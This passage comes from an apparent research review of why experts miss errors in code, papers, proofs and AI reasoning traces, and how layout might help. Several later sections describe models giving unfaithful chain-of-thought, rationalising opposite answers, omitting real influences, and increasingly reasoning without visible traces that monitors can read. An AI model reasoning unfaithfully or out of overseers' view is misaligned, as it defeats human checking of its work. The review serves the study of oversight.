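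Size had a clearer effect. Reviewers found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones, so dividing long work into smaller reviews might help. But the changes contained different code and different defects, so this does not show that people would find more errors in the same code if they received it in parts. Dividing the code could also split a delocalised defect across separate reviews.

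Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested more explicit guidance in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* They assigned professional developers to review code in their own way, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that broke the task into parts and removed unneeded information. Each developer did three reviews. A checklist is a form of signalling because it draws attention to what matters, and the guided version was meant to reduce cognitive load further.

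The guided checklist was more effective than the ordinary one in a simple review but less effective in a complex one. Cognitive load theory would more naturally predict the opposite, since guidance that removes more load should help most when the task is hardest. Overall, the researchers did not find a strong relationship between guidance and performance. They mainly compared simple and complex reviews, so the study does not establish that guidance helped with the delocalised defects for which working memory seems to matter.

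The checklist showed some potential to lower cognitive load but, unexpectedly, higher load was associated with better performance. The researchers suggest that this may be because participants generally found few defects. Perhaps those who made a serious attempt to understand the code felt more load and found more defects. Although the participants were professional developers, most had little or no experience of code review.

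### Peer reviewers and planted errors

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's peer reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, so they missed about 75%. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number.

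In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter, Nick Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 BMJ reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed between 67% and 71% of the major errors.

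A reviewer may stop listing errors after finding one that justifies rejection, so some unreported errors may not be real misses. But this cannot be the main explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often found the biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the others.

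Some of the reviewers were trained between the first and second papers, either at a workshop or with a self-study package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier report by the same team, reports that the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper, while the untrained group found 2.13. Training therefore lowered the miss rate from about 76% to 66%, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

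Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, at 92% and 84% in the two trained groups compared with 76% among untrained reviewers. None of the test papers was sound, so training may only have made reviewers more critical of everything.

Medical papers are already structured, normally with separate sections for methods and results, so a specialist knows where to look for how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Reviewers in both studies still missed most of the major errors, which shows that a familiar layout and a knowledgeable reader are not enough to make misses rare. Reviewers might have missed even more in a disorganised paper, but neither study changed the organisation of the text.

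### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A computer can check a proof without the limits of human working memory, but someone must first *formalise* the proof by writing it in a sufficiently exact language. Every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps, so the writer cannot leave gaps for an expert to fill.

The longest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. Mathematicians had accepted the human proof, which is about 15,000 pages long, for many years. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote in 24 days. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

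Specialists had therefore missed or tolerated errors in a proof that many people relied on. We cannot calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many people had carefully read each flawed passage. Some readers may have noticed a minor error and silently corrected it, as Weber's mathematicians filled a gap for themselves. The theorem also turned out to be true, so readers who trusted the overall argument were right about the conclusion even where the details were wrong.

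Formalisation is a very strict kind of structure, but a computer finds the errors, so this is not evidence that people would find more errors by reading a formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is a much shorter task than checking 15,000 pages.

### Which kinds of structure lowered experts' misses?

No experiment here clearly shows that experts miss fewer errors when someone reorganises the same text. The evidence is strongest for checklists, though the results were mixed and most of the developers tested were new to reviewing.

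| Kind of structure | Who tried it | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checklist for code | Professional developers, mostly new to reviewing | Perhaps fewer in a complex review |
| Guided checklist for code | The same developers | Perhaps fewer in a simple review |
| Different order of code changes | Mostly professional developers | No demonstrated reduction |
| Leron's levels | Mathematics students | Not tested |
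| Links and explanations in e-proofs | Mathematics students | Not tested |
| Lamport's nested steps | Lamport and others who write proofs this way | Not tested in a controlled experiment |
| Formalisation | Axiom Math's staff and AI agents | Exposed errors in published work, but a computer did the checking |

Training temporarily reduced the number of errors peer reviewers missed, but it did so by changing what they knew, without changing the papers. The finding about delocalised defects is a better guide to what to try next. If working memory matters mainly for errors that span several places, researchers should test links and levels on long proofs or programs that contain such errors.

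## Experts checking AI reasoning

Specialists check AI models' reasoning mostly so that researchers can build datasets for testing automatic checkers. Researchers treat the specialists' verdicts as the correct answers, so they rarely measure how many errors the specialists missed. The best clues to those missed errors come from cases where two specialists disagreed or where one had to correct their own work.

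### Who read the reasoning, and for how long

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench, the source of ReasonDiag's test traces. DeltaBench covers mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems.

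| | He and colleagues | *FindTheFlaws* | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,236 long traces | Solutions in five subjects | 200 solutions with 1,860 steps |
| Readers | 74 people with master's degrees or doctorates | Specialists, including clinicians | 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees |
| Time or cost per item | About $15 | Median of 29 minutes per medical question | 90 minutes to grade, 63 to review |
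| Readers per item | Three annotators and two reviewers | Two for the Python arguments | One annotator, then three rounds of review |
| Disagreements | No published rate | "Ambiguous" label for sentences that only one reviewer flagged | No published rate |

Careful checking is slow. Annotators spent nearly ten minutes on each step of the olympiad solutions, which averaged about nine steps, and the longest solution took up to four hours. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and AI models. In an earlier project, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students needed only about six minutes per response.

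DeltaBench's annotators and reviewers are very unlikely to have worked as slowly as the olympiad annotators. If the $15 per trace was split evenly among three annotators and two reviewers, each earned $3 per trace. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens, which would take more than ten minutes just to read. The annotators and reviewers probably missed some errors.

Several rounds of review may also be less thorough than they sound. Pandit and colleagues put the total work at over 500 hours. Spending 90 minutes grading each of 200 solutions and 63 minutes reviewing it would take 510 hours, so the 63 minutes probably covers all three rounds of review, or about 21 minutes per round. In that time, a reviewer could question someone else's labels but not repeat the 90-minute grading. If the first annotator missed a subtle error, the reviewers could easily have missed it too.

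### What a second reader noticed

Unlike DeltaBench and Hard2Verify, *FindTheFlaws* includes something close to a count of errors that one reader missed and another caught. Some of its arguments about Python programs reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and for most of these, only one of two annotators saw the flaw.

We can estimate from this how much each annotator missed. Suppose that two equally skilled annotators work independently and each notices a share *h* of the flaws. Both notice *h*² of them, and exactly one notices 2*h*(1 − *h*). For the second figure to be larger,

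2*h*(1 − *h*) > *h*², so *h* < 2/3.

Each annotator therefore missed more than a third of the flaws, and more than a ninth were missed by both. The true figures could be lower if some flaws that only one annotator reported were not real. They could also be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one expert to find is probably hard for the other, and nobody can directly count the flaws that both missed.

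Clinicians had similar trouble with medical answers, accepting about 56% of the flawed ones as sound in *FindTheFlaws*. Models had made these errors naturally, which perhaps made them harder to spot than errors planted by researchers. High-school graduates in the experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted a similar share of wrong answers, though the problems were too different for a fair comparison. *FindTheFlaws* also describes its expert estimates as conservative. Still, knowing the subject does not seem to guarantee a low miss rate.

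By early 2025, leading models matched or beat these expert estimates on most of the five datasets. Today's models are much stronger, so the datasets are now more useful for studying human reviewers than for testing the best AI checkers.

### Dividing traces into sections

He et al. reorganised their traces before anyone annotated them. They first split each trace into steps at the blank lines. They thought many of these steps were too small or contributed too little to be worth judging one by one, so they had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each meant to be an independent subtask, and write a short summary of each section. They divided any section of more than 50 steps again. The average trace had 16 sections.

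The annotators then worked through the sections in order. For each one, they recorded whether the model had changed strategy, whether the reasoning was useful, whether it contained an error and whether the model had reconsidered its work. If they found an error, they identified the first wrong step, explained it and corrected it.

According to He and colleagues, dividing the traces into sections made them more comprehensible and much easier to annotate. Cognitive load theory would predict this, since headings and boundaries save the reader from working out which steps belong together. But no group annotated the undivided traces, so we can't tell whether sections reduced missed errors, saved time or only made the job more pleasant.

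Dividing a solution into sections could even make some errors harder to find. If GPT-4 had divided the school play solution, it might have put the ticket count in one section and the costs in another. An annotator checking the costs would have to go back to another section to discover that 300 was out of date, and would be less likely to do so if they treated the sections as independent subtasks.

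The form that annotators filled in may also have mattered more than the sections, since someone who has to give a verdict on every part cannot skip any. Pandit and colleagues found that changing the verdicts requested affected AI checkers even when the text stayed the same. They asked 23 models either to name the first flawed step directly or to judge every step, in which case the first step marked wrong counted as the answer. On a score that combined performance on flawed and sound solutions, 12 models did better when they judged every step, and 11 did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52 to 63 out of 100, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34. People may respond differently, but an experiment on sections should ask for the same verdicts with and without them.

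DeltaBench also found that general-purpose models that read the whole trace became worse at finding flawed sections as traces grew longer, while models trained to score one section at a time were steadier. This does not establish that dividing the text helps, because the two groups were different kinds of model. The steadier models also scored lower overall.

The annotators could expect to find errors because He and colleagues had used automatic checks to select traces that probably ended in a wrong answer. This gave the annotators more reason to keep looking than reviewers have in ordinary work.

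Model scores on DeltaBench are mainly of historical interest. The best model in February 2025, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the flawed sections, and only 37% of the sections it marked were flawed. GPT-5 later scored somewhat higher on the traces used to test ReasonDiag, though that test counted sentences instead of sections. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

### Agreeing on which step is wrong

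Experts can agree quite well when they only have to decide whether a response contains an error. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, three annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100 on 210 responses. F1 is high only when a reader catches most of the flawed responses and rarely flags sound ones. However, the researchers chose tasks with clear criteria and removed responses that were a matter of opinion.

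Reviewers find it harder to agree about longer scientific reasoning. The best evidence from independent judgments is still the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, where pairs of annotators agreed on which exact step was wrong half as often as they agreed on whether there was an error. *FindTheFlaws* reports the same kind of ambiguity, even when people already knew both the correct and the flawed answers.

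Some errors have no obvious location. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but forgets zero, every sentence in it may still be true. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the last step wrong in such cases, unless the missing case belonged to an intermediate result, in which case they were to mark the step that stated that result. These rules probably made the labels more consistent, but a reviewer who had not read them could find the gap and still mark a different step.

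Researchers must also decide how to score the steps after an error. Pandit and colleagues counted every step that depended on a mistake as incorrect, even if its own logic was sound. Under this rule, a ten-step proof with an error in step 4 has seven incorrect steps if all the later steps depend on that error. A reviewer who marks only step 4 would miss six of the seven, or 86%. The same reviewer would have a perfect score under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues used, where reviewers had to find only the first false claim.

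A layout could therefore appear to lower the miss rate just because it shows which steps depend on which. The red lines in ReasonDiag, for example, might help people mark all seven steps without helping anyone notice the error in step 4. To measure whether people notice more errors, researchers should count the original errors separately from their consequences.

The olympiad solutions were also neater than ordinary traces because Pandit and colleagues had asked the models for careful proofs in marked steps, then removed unsuitable responses, including some with a few long, dense steps. Their annotators therefore did not face much of the disorder that better organisation is supposed to fix.

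In October 2025, GPT-5 was the best of the 29 models they tested at judging whether each of these solutions was sound as a whole, with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions did much worse on average, although they included the much newer Claude Fable 5. The material was different and some of the eight models were weak, but a model's good score on one set of solutions is a poor guide to its score on another.

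### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Experts also see errors that are not there. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Each had a definite answer, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, got 49 right.

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. The researchers went back to the experts who had set those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected them, all of Astra's answers to those problems proved right, so most of Astra's apparent failures were due to the experts' errors.

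Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so these were not mistakes in reading a trace. But a reviewer who compares a trace with their own solution can make the same mistake, marking a sound step as flawed because it conflicts with their result.

This becomes more of a problem as models improve. Suppose that 5% of experts' solutions are wrong, that experts and models make their mistakes independently, and that two wrong answers never match. If a model gets half of 1,000 problems wrong, it will disagree with the experts on 525 of them and be right on 25 of those, or about 5%. If it gets only 2% wrong, it will disagree on 69 and be right on 49 of those, or about 71%. Experts can therefore reasonably trust their own solution over the weaker model's, but they should check it again before rejecting the stronger model's answer.

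Other physics tests have had similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the best models had nearly saturated the tests.

The labels in Hard2Verify could contain mistakes of this kind too. GPT-5 marked as incorrect about 61 steps that the human annotators had passed. Pandit and colleagues count these as GPT-5's false alarms, but some could be errors that every human reader missed. Experts could find out with little work by rechecking those steps.

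Some of the models' real mistakes in *TheoPhysEval* resemble the stale number in the school play problem. For one calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified. On another problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime without adapting them to the four dimensions in the question. Someone who checked only the calculations could miss these mistakes. A note saying where each formula came from and when it holds might well help an expert catch them.

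Structure might help even more when experts review work outside their own specialty. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and they think a specialist in one of their example problems would probably not know the terminology of the others. Distinguished physicists on a review panel could therefore be novices on most of the traces they review.

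### A proposal for reviewers under pressure

None of these projects gave specialists the same flawed reasoning in differently organised versions, so they don't show whether structure helps professional reviewers. A proposal from computer security comes closer, though nobody has tested it on people yet. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine crew member who must review an AI system's reasoning about possible cyberattacks while doing other work.

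Their system would estimate how busy the crew member is from data that the submarine already records. Operating at periscope depth or tracking more than 15 nearby vessels, for example, would indicate a high load. When the crew member had time, they would review more complete traces. When they were busy, the system would handle most alerts itself and show only the riskiest traces, each as a single highlighted step. It would also save the traces it had handled, and sometimes require a human review so that the crew member didn't start approving everything automatically.

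Conklin and colleagues present their central claim, that such data can predict when people review less well, as a hypothesis. But structure might matter in this setting even to experts who normally cope without it, because a trace that usually fits in their working memory may not fit when other duties take up part of it. Removing some unnecessary searching could make it fit again.

Showing only a highlighted step may remove too much context, though. A crew member who saw only the equivalent of step 7 in the school play problem would have no reason to reject it. The system would also have to choose the right step to highlight. A useful experiment would give security analysts the same flawed traces in three forms: the full trace, a highlighted step alone, and a highlighted step with its current premises beside it. Each form would be tested with and without a demanding second task. According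 to cognitive load theory, the premises should help most when the analysts are busy and the error depends on something far back in the trace.

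## Causes of missed errors that structure does not remove

The submarine crew member in Conklin and colleagues' proposal might miss an error for lack of working memory. Reviewers with sufficient working memory also miss errors, and a better layout may do little for them. If most misses occur despite sufficient working memory, cognitive load theory could be right about working memory and still be a poor guide to catching errors.

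### When errors are rare

People often miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

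The same thing seems to happen to professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, keeping the share of all cases that showed cancer to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

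| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one found each of the other eight. The images were the same, so their layout cannot explain the difference. The setting might explain it, although one would expect the radiologists to be less careful when they knew that no patient depended on their verdicts.

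These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer change was in the criterion, which reflects how much evidence the radiologists required before flagging a case. It was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people's criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished.

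Cognitive load theory does not include how common errors are as a factor. According to the theory, a reviewer should be equally likely to miss the old ticket count in the school play problem whether the previous hundred traces were all sound or half were flawed. If the rarity of errors matters, the reviewer should miss it more often after a hundred sound traces.

Better organisation could still help a reviewer who expects few errors. The definitions of d′ and c imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c, so we can calculate miss rates for a hypothetical layout that raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.0.

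| | Misses at d′ = 1.5 | Misses at d′ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors common (c = 0) | 23% | 16% |
| Errors rare (c = 0.5) | 40% | 31% |

Well-organised traces reduce missed errors whether or not the reviewer expects to find any. But a reviewer who expects errors would miss fewer in a badly organised trace than a reviewer who doesn't expect them would miss in a well-organised one.

Reviewers may also miss rare kinds of error more often than common ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may therefore reliably catch the arithmetic slips they see every day but miss an unstated assumption that fails once in a thousand traces.

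Rarity may not affect trace reviewers in the same way. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people in some search experiments get so used to answering "absent" that they press the key too soon. That is unlikely to happen to someone who spends ten minutes on a trace. Trace reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's criterion less when they weren't told this after every image.

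Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort things into categories without feedback. As examples of one category become scarcer, people start to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. Whether a step "follows" is often a borderline judgment, so reviewers who rarely see a real error might start flagging harmless gaps, which would raise their false-alarm rate but might not raise their miss rate.

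### Boredom and long sessions

People may miss rare targets partly because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else.

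People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, they also reported more mind wandering when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target rarity barely improved their predictions of who would miss a target. The researchers still think rarity probably has some effect of its own, partly because many earlier experiments found one. The experiment also relied on self-reports, and people who sensed they had answered carelessly may have been more likely to say their minds had wandered.

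Attention can also decline over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators' work, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

A double jump lasts only a moment, but a trace stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the step if they notice the lapse. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the signals in these older experiments and medical images, which remain visible until the reader moves on. Kunar and colleagues also cite evidence that attention may not decline in this way when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters to them.

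Reviewers may miss errors because they are bored or because they are overloaded, and these problems call for opposite remedies. If the task demands too little, making a trace easier to read could leave more room for daydreaming. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving reviewers an hour of either very easy or very demanding traces, then giving both groups the same flawed trace. Sweller and colleagues' work on depleted working memory suggests that reviewers would miss more errors after the demanding hour. If boredom is the main cause, they should miss more after the easy hour. A break should help in both cases, so improvement after a break would not show which explanation is right.

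### Trusting a fluent explanation

A reviewer may also be alert and have spare capacity but see no reason to use it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 American adults answered difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers sometimes came with a paragraph of explanation.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
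|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Right answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Rating of the justification for wrong answers (out of 7) | 2.8 | 5.5 |

Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more willing to accept both. The increase for wrong answers was small and, on its own, could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction as the larger increase for right answers. Participants rated the explanations of wrong and right answers almost the same, at about 5.5.

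People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. One of the chatbot's contradictory explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that tidying a trace can make errors harder to catch. Removing the population figures to make the paragraph flow better, for example, would have removed the best evidence against the answer.

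Trust and overload should produce different patterns of errors. A layout that frees working memory should raise sensitivity, while one that only looks more trustworthy should increase misses and reduce false alarms, as colour did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The effect of trust should also be as strong for a three-line solution as for a long one, because it doesn't depend on how much the reader has to remember.

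People also trust a machine more as they see it work reliably. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should because it usually works. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and simple practice does not cure it. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention.

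Cognitive load theory also predicts more misses among busy reviewers, so finding them would not show which explanation is right. Researchers could learn more by changing what reviewers believe about the source. They could give two groups the same traces, telling one group that they came from a highly reliable model and the other that they came from an unreliable one. The traces would require the same working memory from both groups, so if the first group missed more errors, trust would be the likely reason.

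Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who leave the work to agents may also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues rely on existing research and did no new experiment, but their argument is a reason to doubt that one good layout would keep a reviewer effective for years.

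### Knowing better and not noticing

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Readers seem to check only whether a word roughly fits its context, without comparing the sentence with what they know.

In 2017 Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh tested whether experts miss false assumptions in their own field. They gave biology and history graduate students questions that contained such errors, such as one asking in which American state the forty-niners searched for oil (they searched for gold). The students knew they should watch for errors. They noticed more of them in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the false word.

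Overload does not easily explain this, because the question is one sentence long and the reader needs only one fact to reject it. Links between steps would not easily fix it either, because the missing premise is in the reader's memory rather than elsewhere in the text. In the problem about pens, any reviewer knows that two boxes of 12 hold 24, but the claim that 20 pens would fill them sounds right.

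Researchers could identify such misses by asking reviewers afterwards about the relevant fact. A reviewer who accepted the sentence but can immediately say how many pens two boxes hold had the knowledge to catch the error. If such misses were as common in two-line solutions as in long traces, limited working memory would be an unlikely cause.

Experts can also overlook something because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists failed to report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 participants without medical training noticed it either.

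It would be unfair to call the radiologists incompetent for missing the gorilla, since nobody had asked them to look for one. Trace reviewers are in a similar position because they do not know what kind of error to expect. Someone checking calculations might read past a step that answers a different question from the one the user asked. Overload may contribute to such misses, since searching for nodules is demanding. But a layout that made calculations easier to check would not necessarily help, and it could keep the reviewer's attention on the calculations, much as a misleading error mark would.

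### When the trace does not show what the model did

A reviewer who reads every line correctly may still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can work this out. They first needed to know which sentences in the reasoning had influenced which others.

Levy and colleagues chose a target sentence in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again from the remaining text. They removed all randomness from the model's word choice, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the target. They repeated this with each earlier sentence except the one immediately before the target. Another model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers discarded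 borderline cases.

They then recruited 80 people with university degrees and asked them 50 questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. People who used AI more often did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question.

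On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Many readers apparently interpreted the text in similar ways, and were often wrong.

One problem asked how far James runs each week if he runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice.

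This example also shows why the low scores do not mean that people are bad at finding errors. Deleting the sentence that repeated "60 m" made no difference because the model could still read the figure in the original question. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started the problem differently. But the claim that each sprint is 60 metres still depends logically on the wording of the problem, and a reviewer who checks it against that wording is right to do so. All the solutions in the study were correct, and nobody was looking for mistakes.

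The average also combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of this gap.

The findings matter more to a reviewer who wants to know why a model made a mistake. In the school play problem, the model seems to have forgotten that it had corrected the number of tickets, but the text cannot prove this. An interface arrow from step 2 to step 7 would accurately show where the figure of 300 first appeared, but a reviewer might take it as a record of what happened inside the model. ReasonDiag's arrows, for example, come from another model's reading of the text.

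If the text leaves out the real influences, better organisation can only make the apparent story easier to follow, although cognitive load theory might lead us to expect it to help people understand the process. Readers might then believe a wrong story more firmly. This is only a prediction, because Levy and colleagues did not compare different layouts.

Some problems are visible only when someone compares two traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south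 of" means little for places on different continents.

A reviewer might reject the argument in a single trace, but could not learn from that trace that the model used a different standard when the question was reversed. The researchers think the model may lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it, although the wording of a question may also affect which facts it recalls. Such contradictions appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are all old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

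A trace can also omit something that mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases where nobody could have predicted from a model's written reasoning what it would do, even though the reasoning contained no false claim about the cause. The study also tested tools for examining a model's internals, but these did no better than reading the transcript alone, so traces are still worth reading even though they are incomplete.

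The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training.

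### Using structure to change how people review

Structure that requires reviewers to give a verdict on every part, like the form He and colleagues used, might counter boredom and misplaced trust as well as overload. They did not test whether the form reduced misses, and a similar requirement had mixed results with the AI checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested.

The closest evidence on people comes from visual search, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of it. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people chose the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But this method makes people choose an item in every image, even when there is no target. When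 other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

A trace reviewer could similarly name the most suspicious step in every trace before deciding whether it is flawed. This might get reviewers to look at the right step, but the search experiments suggest they could still dismiss it when deciding. It would therefore make sense to record both answers and send the most suspicious steps to another reviewer.

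Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. In some experiments, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but they neither searched more thoroughly nor missed fewer rare targets. Splitting the image in half did not help either. These results weaken the case that dividing a trace into sections will make people check all of it. But filling in a form that requires a verdict takes more than a glance, and nobody in those experiments had to give a reason for each part of the image they rejected. Reviewers who have to write down what a step depends on might find it harder to approve the step without thinking.

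Changing how often reviewers meet errors may work better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays in which a T was more common and told the students afterwards whether it had been there. The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false-alarm rate stayed at about 2% or less. For reasoning traces, this would mean mixing in some with known errors and telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed.

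*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including making people respond more slowly. Only short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

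Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit of adding targets depended on how closely they resembled the real ones. After searching for many Ts, people looked more readily at T-like shapes but did not inspect more of the display. Reviewers who practise on planted arithmetic slips may therefore get better only at finding arithmetic slips. Whoever plants the errors would need to include old values, missing assumptions and misread questions, and to guess what kinds of error the next model will make.

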